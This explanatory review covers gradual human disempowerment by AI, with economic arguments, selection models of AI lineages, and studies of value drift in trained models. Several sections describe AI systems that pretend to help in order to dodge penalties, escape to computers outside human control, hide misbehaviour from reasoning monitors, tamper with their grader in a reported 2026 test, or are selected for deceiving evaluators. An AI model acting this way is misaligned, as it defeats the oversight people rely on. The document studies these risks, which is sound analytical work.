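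In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and have less say over what companies produced. A company that insisted on close human supervision would fall behind faster rivals. The change could also begin before AI was good enough to replace workers, because a student who expects AI to take over translation has less reason to train as a translator.

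Culture has depended on people too. Ideas and customs are replicators, and until now they have needed human hosts, so a custom that harmed its hosts enough tended to disappear with them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, gives the extreme example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that he says believed in no violence and no sex. AI systems that wrote, recommended and passed on most culture would weaken this limit. Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posted conversations with Sydney and journalists' articles about it became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney has done little harm, but it spread partly because models can reproduce it easily.

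Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. Strong institutions may survive such a windfall, though, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

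AI could also replace soldiers and police officers, including those who would refuse to fire on a crowd. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit that runs a podcast, that human soldiers also make coups harder. If someone announces on the radio that they are the new president, people can ring the soldiers they know to find out whether it's true. A robot army would obey whoever controlled its software.

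### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people who lose influence in one area could win it back through another. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains both, but companies can also use their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. Companies that profit from replacing people could likewise lobby against limits on AI, then spend the extra profits on more lobbying.

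A remedy in one area can also leave people exposed in another. If AI took most jobs and the government paid everyone an income out of taxes on AI, people could afford to buy things again. But they would depend on the government for their income, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Giving voters more control over the government would help only if AI-made culture had not already changed what voters wanted.

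The paper's proposals include compulsory human oversight of important decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests. According to the paper, limits on AI will probably be mostly stopgaps. A company gains more from evading a rule that costs it more profit, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind others. The paper also states that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Assadi's safeguards would help, since countries that could trust each other's promises would not have to replace their citizens to keep up.

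### What a person could earn beside cheap AI

Some economists expect people to keep their jobs because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies this principle to AI. A highly skilled worker who spends the day on an assembly line can't also teach at a university, so it makes sense to leave the assembly line to someone else. It would make sense for AI to leave some tasks to people for the same reason.

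Suppose an AI worker costs $2 a day to run and can draft 10 contracts or translate 100 letters in that time, while a person can draft one contract or translate 50 letters. In the time it takes to translate a letter, the AI could draft a tenth of a contract, but the person could draft only a fiftieth. Output is therefore highest if the person translates and the AI drafts. But AI can translate a letter for 2 cents, and no customer will pay a person more than that, so the person earns at most $1 a day, and someone who could match the AI's output would earn at most $2.

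Comparative advantage guarantees people something to sell, but not a wage they can live on, as Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's essay on wages. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which still work in entertainment but are far fewer than before the car.

The example assumes that AI is plentiful. Suppose chips were so scarce that an AI worker could earn its owner $500 a day designing drugs. The owner would then charge at least $5 to have it translate a letter, and a person could earn up to $250 a day translating letters. Human wages could stay high for years while factories couldn't make enough chips. But those profits would also encourage companies to build more factories, and the price of AI work would then fall, as wages did in Hanson's model of uploads.

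More hardware requires more energy and land, which people also need. Suppose $1 of the AI's $2 goes to land and energy, and a person needs $15 a day to live, $10 of which depends on the price of land and energy. The table shows what happens if that price rises fivefold.

| | At first | After the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Highest wage for a day of AI-level work | $2 | $6 |
| A person's living costs | $15 | $55 |
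| Shortfall | $13 | $49 |

The wage rises because AI has become more expensive to run, but living costs rise by more. This result would change if AI used far more energy than a person for the same work. Barnett expects AI to become more efficient than people, because even on hardware that used as much energy as a brain, it would not get tired or lazy. Without AI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, since workers starve and the shortage of labour pushes pay back up, but more copies of an AI would fill that shortage.

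Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages rising for many years after AI can do every job. He doesn't expect this to last forever, because even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In January 2025 he guessed that the chance of wages falling below subsistence was one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The 20-year guess depends heavily on how soon AI can do physical as well as mental work.

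### Ownership and transfers

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help a small group seize power, objected to Kulveit and colleagues that people with enough investments don't need wages. If people own the AI systems, he argued, the income from AI goes to people. Even if AI systems could keep their own wages, competition between copies might leave them with little to save, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson expected great inequality among people, but he didn't expect everyone to become poor. He suggested that a government could give each citizen a fund to invest and let them spend only the interest, so that nobody had to rely on a new payment from the state every year.

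Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could turn into the second. If the economy grew a thousandfold while people's share of its income fell from 100% to 1%, their income would rise tenfold. But if the price of land also rose a thousandfold, that income would buy only a hundredth as much land as before.

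In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gave several reasons why ownership might protect people less than it seems to. Before the industrial revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to others. He also said that in 2025 most of the big AI companies were private, so ordinary savers couldn't buy shares in them directly. Savers can buy shares once a company lists on the stock market, but by then they have missed its earlier growth.

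Governments can also take property legally. Property taxes already push some old people out of houses that are larger than they need. Duvenaud imagines a future government that considers it a "criminally decadent" waste of space for a hundred people or fewer to occupy an acre that could support millions of digital minds. His interviewer objected that people would surely have negotiated a permanent reserve on Earth by then, since outer space offers so much more room. Duvenaud asked who would sign the agreement. A city with one government can protect the forest next to it, but if each landowner decides separately, one of them will eventually want the last few trees that the forest's monkeys live in.

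If every person qualifies for a basic income, groups with more children receive a growing share of the money. Digital minds that counted as people could bankrupt the scheme by copying themselves, as Bostrom warned. Selection would then favor those who qualify for the income. Politics would also become more bitter, because people who couldn't earn more could improve their position only by persuading the government to pay their group more, often at another group's expense. Duvenaud expects many of the unemployed to become full-time activists, and governments to restrict protest because they could no longer function if they allowed it.

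Duvenaud admits he has no decisive argument that people would fail to keep even a small income from the machine economy. A small share might be plenty, since today's entire world output would be only 0.1% of an economy a thousand times larger. This is a strong reason to expect people to live well while land and energy are plentiful, but a weaker one once land and energy are scarce, because keeping an acre then costs as much as its most productive use would earn.

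### Whether loyal AI would warn people in time

Davidson also questioned whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI truly on their side might look after their interests better than they could. He thought letting people make the big decisions might one day seem like leaving them to a ten-year-old. He could imagine all of humanity losing power even if AI did what its users wanted, but he guessed that this was a tenth as likely as a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

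His main reason was that a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. They would want to keep their power, could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose it, and are few enough to reach a deal. A slow process would also leave time to respond. In an online discussion, Duvenaud credited Ryan Greenblatt and others with a similar point, that AI agents loyal to a person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem for them.

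Duvenaud calls loyal AI the biggest reason for hope, but he told 80,000 Hours that it might not be enough. People can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it. Governments might also limit citizens to restricted AI that won't help them organise an effective protest. Davidson tried to build the strongest case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In that scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop offering honest AI because its answers make them look bad. He still thought a change that large was unlikely, since employees and owners would want honest AI for their own use.

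Some of the paper's defenders reply that caution is a disadvantage. They imagine two groups, each with its own AI. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B gives the same instruction but adds that its human members must stay in charge. The defenders expect group A to win and its humans to lose control. Group B is at a disadvantage even if its AI is perfectly loyal, because it can't know that without expensive checks, which group A skips.

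Critics answer that B's AI could compete just as hard and let the humans decide later how to use what it gains, which was the Eudaimonians' strategy. Critics and defenders disagree largely about whether caution delays B once or keeps slowing it down. Suppose both groups start at the same size and double every year. If B stops for a month to check its AI and then grows as fast as A, it stays at 94% of A's size. If checking slows B's growth by a tenth forever, B is half of A's size after ten years and 3% after fifty. Every new generation of AI may need new checks, which favours the defenders, although loyal AI could do much of the checking and reduce the delay.

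Cowen, the economist who had asked Hendrycks for a formal model, asked when humans had ever been in control. He expected "checks and balances forever", because AI systems in China and America were unlikely to conspire with each other against people. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy. If owners get better results from an AI that doesn't have to ask permission, they will let it act alone, and many owners can give away control separately. He added that checks and balances among humans don't keep monkeys alive. The paper's argument requires only that institutions have had to keep people alive and productive, which can be true even though Cowen is right that nobody has ever steered civilisation as a whole.

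### Duvenaud's estimate

Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, meaning that almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are not literally dead. They might, for example, have been forced to become poor-quality digital copies that nobody ever runs. The figure covers more than gradual disempowerment, since he thinks people will most likely lose influence gradually for a while, then quickly lose the rest through a coup or a failure of alignment.

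Duvenaud's main reason is competition. He thinks every kind of animal has had to evolve into something morally alien to it or die out, and that avoiding this fate would be unprecedented. Empires have tried to make their values permanent and have always failed. Even the human body gets cancer, though it has immune cells to police its other cells. His interviewer instead expected one group to take over completely or the main powers to agree to divide the resources in space. Duvenaud called the question wide open and said nobody should take his answer very seriously.

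The comparison with animals supports his view that competition is powerful, but animals, unlike humans, can't foresee the process or sign treaties to stop it. His 70–80% estimate also depends on his values, so someone could accept all of his predictions and still disagree with most of it. He would count the death of his family and most of humanity as close to doom even if interesting beings replaced them. If he thought that flourishing competition was good in itself, his estimate would fall to 5–10%, and his remaining worry would be a permanent world power with the wrong values.

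### The job market in late 2026

The American labour market was weak at the end of 2026 but not collapsing. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November. Economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026), and the government also lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs. Hourly pay rose 3.0% over the year while inflation was near 4%, so an average hour's pay bought about 1% less than a year earlier. Yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier.

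AI may be affecting hiring more than firing. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggested that its effects were appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) also found a smaller effect than one might expect. But slow hiring has other possible causes. An economist quoted by Carbonaro said that with an ageing workforce and less immigration, the country needs fewer new jobs to keep everyone employed.

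*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs thought mass layoffs from AI had been delayed and expected another year of little hiring or firing.

These figures are poor evidence for or against the long-run theory, which concerns AI that can do nearly all work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps improving without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first, as in Hanson's model of machine intelligence, and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. A healthy job market in the early years would therefore fit both the theory and the optimists' view that people will always find well-paid work.

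Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures that are not included in monthly job figures, such as AI's share of economic output, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. Lichtenberg also reported that some sceptics think managers keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output. Employees kept for such reasons would still have an income, but their employer would no longer depend on their work.

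## Mathematical models of human and AI coexistence, 2024 to 2026

Even if employers come to depend less on people, AI systems may still depend on people to power and repair them. Butler expected such dependence to make machines kind. Lo and Zhao tested this in a mathematical model and found that dependence helps people only if it gives helpful AI systems an advantage over unhelpful ones. If a thriving human population benefits all AI systems equally, a system that does nothing for people gets the same benefit without the effort of helping, so it leaves more copies than a helpful one.

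### Help as insurance

The basic unit of the mathematical model is an AI instance, meaning the computing power needed to run one copy of a standard AI model. In each generation, an instance either provides a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure, or uses all its resources to copy itself. Lo and Zhao call an instance "aligned" if it provides the service, whatever its goals, because the mathematical model describes only behaviour. Members of a lineage inherit a probability of helping. If that probability is 0.4, about 40% of them help at any time.

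A shock occasionally hits a whole lineage at once, because its instances share the same weights, data centres and power supplies, and a single fault can stop them all. People then restore some of the instances, and if they can tell which ones have been useful, they restore more of those. Helping people therefore leaves a lineage with fewer copies in normal times but lets it recover better from a shock.

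Whether the insurance is worthwhile depends on long-run growth, which multiplies from one generation to the next. A population that grows by half and then shrinks by half ends up at 75% of its original size (1.5 × 0.5), although the two growth factors average 1. Lo and Zhao therefore average the logarithms of the growth factors, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the factors. One very bad generation counts heavily in this average, and a growth factor of zero ends the lineage however well it did before. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies the same method to agents that must choose between finishing a task and behaving properly. In its extreme case, every copy always puts the task first, and the lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards proper conduct.

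Suppose a shock strikes one generation in ten and helping uses 20% of an instance's resources. After a shock, instances recover only if people restore them, and people restore 90% of helpful instances and 10% of the others. In a generation without a shock, an instance that only copies itself leaves 1.5 successors.

| Share of instances helping | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a shock | Growth over nine normal generations and one shock |
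|---|---|---|---|
| None | ×1.50 | ×0.10 | ×3.8 |
| 39% | ×1.38 | ×0.41 | ×7.6 |
| All | ×1.20 | ×0.90 | ×4.6 |

The lineage that never helps leaves the most successors in an average generation, 1.36 per instance compared with 1.29 for the mixed lineage. But it grows slowest in the long run because each shock destroys nine-tenths of it.

### How much help selection favours

Lo and Zhao's Theorem 1 gives the share of helping that makes a lineage grow fastest. It uses these quantities:

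- p is the chance of a shock in any generation.
- c is the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up by helping.
- s is people's targeting accuracy, the chance that they restore or reward a helpful instance. They do the same for an unhelpful one with chance 1 − s.
- r = 2s − 1 is the difference between those two chances.
- hH is the number of successors that human restoration gives an instance after a shock.
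- hA is the number of successors an instance has after a shock without human help.
- B is the reward people give in normal generations, as a fraction of what an unhelpful instance earns.

If people choose at random (s = ½), selection favours no help at all. If the targeted reward covers the cost of helping (rB ≥ c), selection favours helping all the time. Between these cases, and with no rewards in normal times (B = 0), the best share is

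f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the cost of helping. The next term subtracts for the unhelpful instances that people restore by mistake, and the last one for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

In the example above, p = 0.1, c = 0.2 and s = 0.9, so r = 0.8 and the share is 0.5 − 0.11 ≈ 0.39. If the AI's restoration capacity is a fifth of the human one, the share falls to 0.16. It reaches zero once the AI's capacity exceeds about 0.34 of the human one. Poor judgement can also reduce the share to zero. This happens when targeting accuracy is below about 0.74, even if AI cannot restore itself at all.

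The formula also implies that reliable technology weakens the incentive to help. If shocks hit only one generation in a hundred, the share could not exceed 5% (0.01/0.2), no matter how well people judged.

Ordinary payment may therefore matter more than rescue after a disaster. In the example, a reward of B = 0.1 raises the share from 0.39 to 0.73, and B = 0.25 makes constant helping the best policy. People already pay for AI that serves them, so the case without rewards probably doesn't describe today's market. But customers pay for what benefits them, even if it harms others.

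### How AI could come to need people less

A lineage could also spend resources on its own backups and repairs. In the example, each unit of resources spent on helping yields four units of restoration (r × hH/c, with hH = 1). Selection favours helping as long as the same spending on self-repair yields less than that. If self-repair yields more, selection favours self-reliance, the helpful share drops to zero at once, and people no longer benefit from what the lineage spends on protecting itself.

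Growth in the number of AI instances can have the same result without any new technology. Suppose the AI's own restoration capacity is 5% of the human one, and people can repair only a fixed total amount. If the number of instances grows sevenfold, each gets a seventh as much human help, so the ratio rises to 35% and selection no longer favours helping. Lo and Zhao show that selection for helping is lost permanently if the AI population can keep growing without human restoration. Otherwise, shocks limit its numbers, and helping may return.

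This result depends on the kind of help AI needs. Technicians can replace only a limited number of broken chips, but a software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one.

### Whether people would keep rewarding help

Telling helpful AI systems from unhelpful ones takes effort, but it encourages good behaviour that benefits everyone. Lo and Zhao model a population in which some people make this effort, others restore systems at random, and children inherit their parents' habit. If everyone shares equally in the benefits, the careful people leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear, after which AI systems have no incentive to help.

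Careful choice can survive if people who choose carefully keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only when there are enough such people. In the example, where careful people have an accuracy of 0.9 and the rest choose at random, selection favours any help only when more than 59% of people are careful.

Inheritance is an odd way to model this, since human generations take 25 to 30 years and institutions do much of the judging. But the free-rider problem also arises without inheritance, because a company that tests its AI suppliers thoroughly bears a cost that its competitors avoid. Governments can solve this problem as they solve other free-rider problems, by taxing everyone to pay for the testing.

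### When AI helps too little

A lineage may grow fastest by helping people a little while doing them more harm than good overall. Lo and Zhao write the human growth rate as

g + E × [f × b − (1 − f) × d]

with the symbols simplified here. Without AI, the human population would grow at rate g. E is the influence of AI on human growth, which increases as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. The benefit of helpful activity is b, the harm of self-directed activity is d, and f is again the helpful share.

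If AI's influence can grow without limit, people need at least d/(b + d) of its activity to be helpful, where b is the strength of the benefit from helpful activity and d is the strength of the harm from self-directed activity. This share is one half when benefit and harm are equally strong. In the example where AI has a fifth of the human restoration capacity, selection favours a helpful share of only 0.16, which is enough only if helpful activity does more than five times as much good as self-directed activity does harm. If the share is too small and AI can outgrow people without human help, the human population in the model shrinks towards zero.

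The result is different when AI can't restore itself at all and depends on restoration by humans, which weakens as their numbers fall. A decline in the human population then leaves AI less able to recover from shocks, so AI numbers fall, AI does less harm, and the human population can recover. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, AI starts growing again after this cycle. AI's complete dependence on humans therefore prevents it from driving their numbers steadily down to zero, even when it helps them too little for them to thrive.

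This is a weak safeguard. It doesn't ensure that the human population stays large or that people live well, and the equations allow the population to recover from any size, even one too small for real people to survive. The safeguard also ends once AI can repair itself.

When AI has some ability to repair itself, the outcome can depend on luck. A larger human population can restore more AI, so helping humans becomes more worthwhile, and that help makes the population grow further. A shrinking population makes helping less worthwhile, which leads to further decline. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different random shocks. In 52% of them, the share of helpful AI rose high enough within ten human generations to sustain the human population. In the first human generation of one successful run, five shocks held AI back while the human population grew, compared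 with only one shock in a run that ended badly.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats dependence as a bargain between two populations. AI is fully productive only if people receive a large enough share of resources to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Suppose that share is 20% and AI without people would be half as productive. AI then does better by keeping 80% of the resources at full productivity than by keeping all of them at half. If improved AI could be 90% as productive without people, taking everything would be better. The paper calls the relationship "exchange mutualism" if it survives without AI caring about people, and "care mutualism" if it requires that care. An AI population that cared about people could go on sharing after it stopped needing them, but selection would then act on how much of a disadvantage that care was.

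*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) is more hopeful. It predicts that reciprocity will make coexistence possible under a wider range of conditions and that governance will stabilise it, although too little governance permits domination or collapse. One of its proofs shows that stronger mutual support raises the levels at which the populations settle. But the proof takes the strength of that support as given, and Lo and Zhao worry that competing AI lineages would stop providing it.

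### What penalties select for

People can refuse to run AI systems that behave badly, so they don't have to rely on rewards. Lo and Zhao consider penalizing any instance that evaluators judge to be self-directed by removing a fraction of the copies it would otherwise leave. The evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Helping reduces the number of copies an instance leaves by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping to computers outside human control by 20%. The table shows how many copies each type leaves, compared with 1 for a self-directed instance that faces no penalty.

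| Penalty | Openly self-directed | Helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Helpful instances do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A lighter penalty doesn't make up for what they lose by helping. Above that range, the penalty does too much harm to helpful instances that evaluators misjudge, while the pretenders escape it entirely.

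More accurate evaluation removes this problem. If evaluators were wrong 5% of the time, helpful instances would beat the pretenders even under the maximum penalty. But this holds only because pretending takes more resources than helping in the example. If it took fewer, no penalty could make honest help the best strategy.

Lo and Zhao point to two signs that the concern is realistic. When developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning, strong training pressure led the models to hide it. In the 2026 OpenAI test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The training result is closer to what the mathematical model describes, because training repeatedly favours some behaviours over others.

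Penalising AI also requires people who can manage without it. Suppose keeping the necessary skills reduces people's offspring by 30% in normal times, and each human generation has a 10% chance of an AI failure that only skilled people survive. Selection then favours keeping the skills in a third of cases (0.1/0.3). If helping people reduces AI's replication by 20%, and the heaviest penalty a fully skilled population could impose is a 50% reduction, people need to keep their skills in 40% of cases (0.2/0.5) for the penalty to work. More reliable AI would widen the gap between the skill level that selection favours and the level needed.

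When control ends, selection starts to favor whatever is still rewarded. If people then restore AI at random and helping reduces an instance's reproduction by 5%, the ratio of always-helpful to never-helpful instances falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 AI generations (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Even if helpful instances started out a million times more numerous, the two types would be equal in number after about 270 generations, which is about 135 years at six months per generation or nine months at one day per generation.

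The decline is slower if people still reward help somewhat. In three sets of simulations, the average helpful share was at least 0.87 over the first 50 AI generations after control ended, although selection was lowering it towards values between 0.20 and 0.48. Getting close to those values took 12 to 45 human generations. One of those values was too low to sustain people under the simulation's assumptions, so if a government lifted its controls, decades of good behaviour afterwards would be poor evidence that lifting them had been safe.

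These times rest on the assumption that behaviour changes only because some lineages outgrow others. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, also consider agents that pass on what they learn, and agents that generate and test many variants of themselves. When learning works well enough, passing it on speeds up adaptation, and testing variants speeds it up further. But if the test measures the wrong thing, testing more variants brings agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep improving. Selection on real results can eventually correct this, but perhaps slowly.

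### Self-copying machines in a market

In April 2023, Cowen asked for a formal model of selection among AIs. Six months later, the Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presented the abstract of one by economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. In the full version, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ely and Szentes ask whether a competitive market can tell good machines from bad ones well enough to keep the bad ones from spreading.

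Each machine in the model runs software that sets how many copies it makes before it starts producing goods for people. An efficient machine makes one copy to replace itself, then produces only goods. Firms divide a fixed supply of electricity among the machines.

If buyers understand the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for machines that make too many copies of themselves. Firms then have no reason to give such machines much electricity, so the machines don't spread. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the ones that copy themselves too much get as much electricity as efficient ones and multiply faster. The only stable outcome is then an economy in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

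The striking result is for the case in between. Buyers see how many copies a machine has made, but with some error. However small the error is, the only stable outcome is still the one with no human consumption. The proof starts from a machine that makes h copies, slightly more than one. Even if people destroy its offspring whenever the reading falls outside the normal range, its growth per generation is

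h × (chance that the reading stays within the normal range)

Suppose readings are off by up to 0.1 copies in either direction, and the likelihood of an error falls steadily with its size, reaching zero at 0.1. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives an abnormal reading only 0.5% of the time, so its growth factor is 1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005 and it slowly takes over. A machine that makes 1.03 copies gives an abnormal reading 4.5% of the time and dies out (1.03 × 0.955 ≈ 0.98). Extra copying can therefore spread if it increases in small enough steps.

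Ely and Szentes prove where the economy ends up if nothing else changes, but not how long it takes. At the growth rate in this example, a type of greedy machine that began as one in a million would need about 2,800 generations to become as numerous as the efficient ones. If readings were ten times as accurate, even the most successful greedy type would need about 280,000 generations. Better monitoring could therefore delay this outcome for a long time, but it would not make the efficient economy stable.

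The proof also relies on the largest errors being very rare. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally common, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would give an abnormal reading 5% of the time and would die out if people destroyed its offspring each time.

The model leaves out a further defence for software. A buyer who can't understand a program can still compare it bit by bit with the approved version. This would catch greed caused by a copying error, but not greed introduced as a side effect of an intended upgrade. People in the model also keep control of the electricity. In the final state, electricity is free and firms make no profit, so they lose nothing by leaving the machines running, but a government could still switch the machines off.

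### AI systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models intended upgrades, in which each AI system designs successors that may have little in common with it. People decide how much computing power those successors get. This allocation is the parent system's fitness, so the model describes a breeder scenario.

The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, and a lineage never returns to an earlier design. Fitness need not rise over time, because a system may design successors worse than itself. Long-run success depends on how fast a system's whole line of descendants multiplies. For example, one system might double its numbers in the first generation, after which its descendants only replace themselves. A rival that only replaces itself in the first generation, but whose descendants multiply by 1.1 in each later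 one, will overtake it eight generations later.

Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself. Locked copies preserve earlier progress when new designs fail. Neither locked copies nor error correction protects values against fitter rivals.

This makes the choice of fitness measure crucial. Suppose people give computing power to systems that seem useful, and a system can seem useful by being capable or by deceiving its evaluators. If capability can add up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 3, only a system that maximises both can reach the highest fitness of 13. Harris shows that under the two conditions the population approaches that maximum, so selection produces systems that are both capable and deceptive.

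The result assumes that deception adds to fitness without interfering with capability. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough, selection would act against deception. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with automatic tests of objective tasks, which would remove the reward for fooling people. Systems could still exploit the tests, as some of Cicala and colleagues' programs did with no human judge involved.

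High average fitness may also not be enough for safety. If one bad system could cause a catastrophe, people would need to know how often the process produced such systems.

### Assumptions and missing data

Lo and Zhao's hopeful result depends on copies acting independently. A lineage can hedge against shocks only if some of its instances help while others copy themselves. When all the instances in a lineage do the same thing in each generation, selection favours either constant helping or none. In the worked example, constant helping wins only if AI's own restoration capacity is below about 2.4% of the human one, whereas with independent copies some helping survives until that capacity reaches 34%. Copies of one model share weights and may well respond alike, so the assumption of independence needs testing. Researchers could give many copies the same choice between helping and gaining resources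 and measure how often their decisions match.

The size of the helpful share depends on several quantities that nobody has measured well. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI could not restore itself.

| Assumptions | Combinations with enough help to sustain people |
|---|---|
| Original ranges, no rewards in normal times | 2.4% |
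| More frequent shocks | 11.9% |
| More accurate targeting | 10.4% |
| Cheaper helping | 20.1% |
| People need less help | 5.5% |
| All four changes together | 99.7% |
| Original ranges, reward of 20% in normal times | 36.4% |

These percentages depend on the ranges the two economists chose, so they are not chances of survival. But they show that no single improvement is enough in most cases. Rewards may be the easiest of these to change, since buyers and governments already decide whom to pay.

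The frequency of shocks is especially uncertain. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that stopped every copy in a lineage and would have ended the lineage without outside help. Cloud companies and AI developers could compile such a record from their logs of outages, withdrawn models and security incidents, noting how many copies came back and who restored them. The record would also give a rough measure of targeting accuracy if independent evaluators had scored how much each system benefited or harmed people before it failed.

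Tests like *RepliBench* could track AI's own restoration capacity if they measured both how well agents spread and how well they recover after losing their servers. The disadvantage of helping outsiders is harder to isolate, but a company could run two versions of an agent that differ only in whether they put effort into outsiders' interests, then compare how much each earns and how many copies customers order.

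To test the market model, auditors could plant slightly greedy versions of a program among normal ones and measure how quickly the detection rate falls as the planted versions become less greedy. Developers could test Harris's prediction by letting systems design their successors, with some lineages graded by humans and others graded automatically, and checking whether the human-graded lineages become more deceptive at the same level of capability. This second experiment would need strong containment because it would deliberately select for systems that fool the graders.

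## Whether successors descended from human culture would carry human values, 1988 to 2026

AI systems could stop helping people and still be curious, funny and kind to one another, or they could keep people safe without caring about anything. The mathematical models of coexistence measure only help and harm, so they might not distinguish successors with worthwhile values from machines with none. Whether human values would be lost depends on which values the successors start with and which survive later changes. Whether that loss would be a disaster also depends on whether a civilisation with different values could be good by standards other than ours.

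### What the first generation inherits

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected humanity's "own artificial progeny" to take its place. He argued that people inherit both genes and a culture, which they store in nervous systems, libraries and computers. In his view, culture still depended on people, but once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, it could pass from machine to machine, and human DNA would be "out of a job". Moravec did not think this meant oblivion. He considered it devastating that much of what a person learns dies with them, while their genes usually live on in relatives.

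Moravec's argument explains how culture could outlast biology, but culture contains much besides values. A robot could inherit all of moral philosophy without caring about anyone. Moravec hoped people would use their limited foresight to "guide the watchmaker's hand", a reference to Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker.

Emulations would inherit more, because a brain scan would copy a person's motives along with their knowledge. But they might inherit it from very few people, since Hanson expected employers to copy a small number of outstanding workers. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner whose host told his guests, all AI workers, that they were the last generation who would have to think about biological reproduction, since they could upload themselves instead. A world populated by copies of such a small group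 might preserve that group's values very well but lose everyone else's.

Language models are trained on the writing of an enormous number of people, including their propaganda and cruelty. Later training heavily influences which of the attitudes in that writing a model normally expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked this process in four models from Meta and Alibaba. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion. They used another AI model to classify each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral.

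Most of the change came in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. One set of examples raised a small Meta model's neutrality on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the model was close to peak neutrality within the first 9% of this training. Another set left the model's neutrality almost unchanged but raised its support for immigration by 15 points.

The first set came from people's conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that often gave neutral answers. The new model probably learned its neutrality from GPT-3.5, not from the public. So current AI already descends from human culture partly through other AI, and the share that comes through other AI could grow.

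Developers usually follow this with preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. It changed values less, because the two answers in a pair usually expressed similar values. One method still raised support on climate change by 27 points. When Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs with clearly opposed values, preference training could reshape a model's stance.

All of these measure what models write when asked for an opinion. An agent that gives humane answers may still act differently when the humane choice would lose it a sale.

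### What later training preserves

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to American survey questions where the majority answer differed between two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats. The training mixtures ranged from all one group's answers to all the other's, in steps of 10%. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more lopsided than the mixture. Letting the models reason before answering mostly removed this exaggeration.

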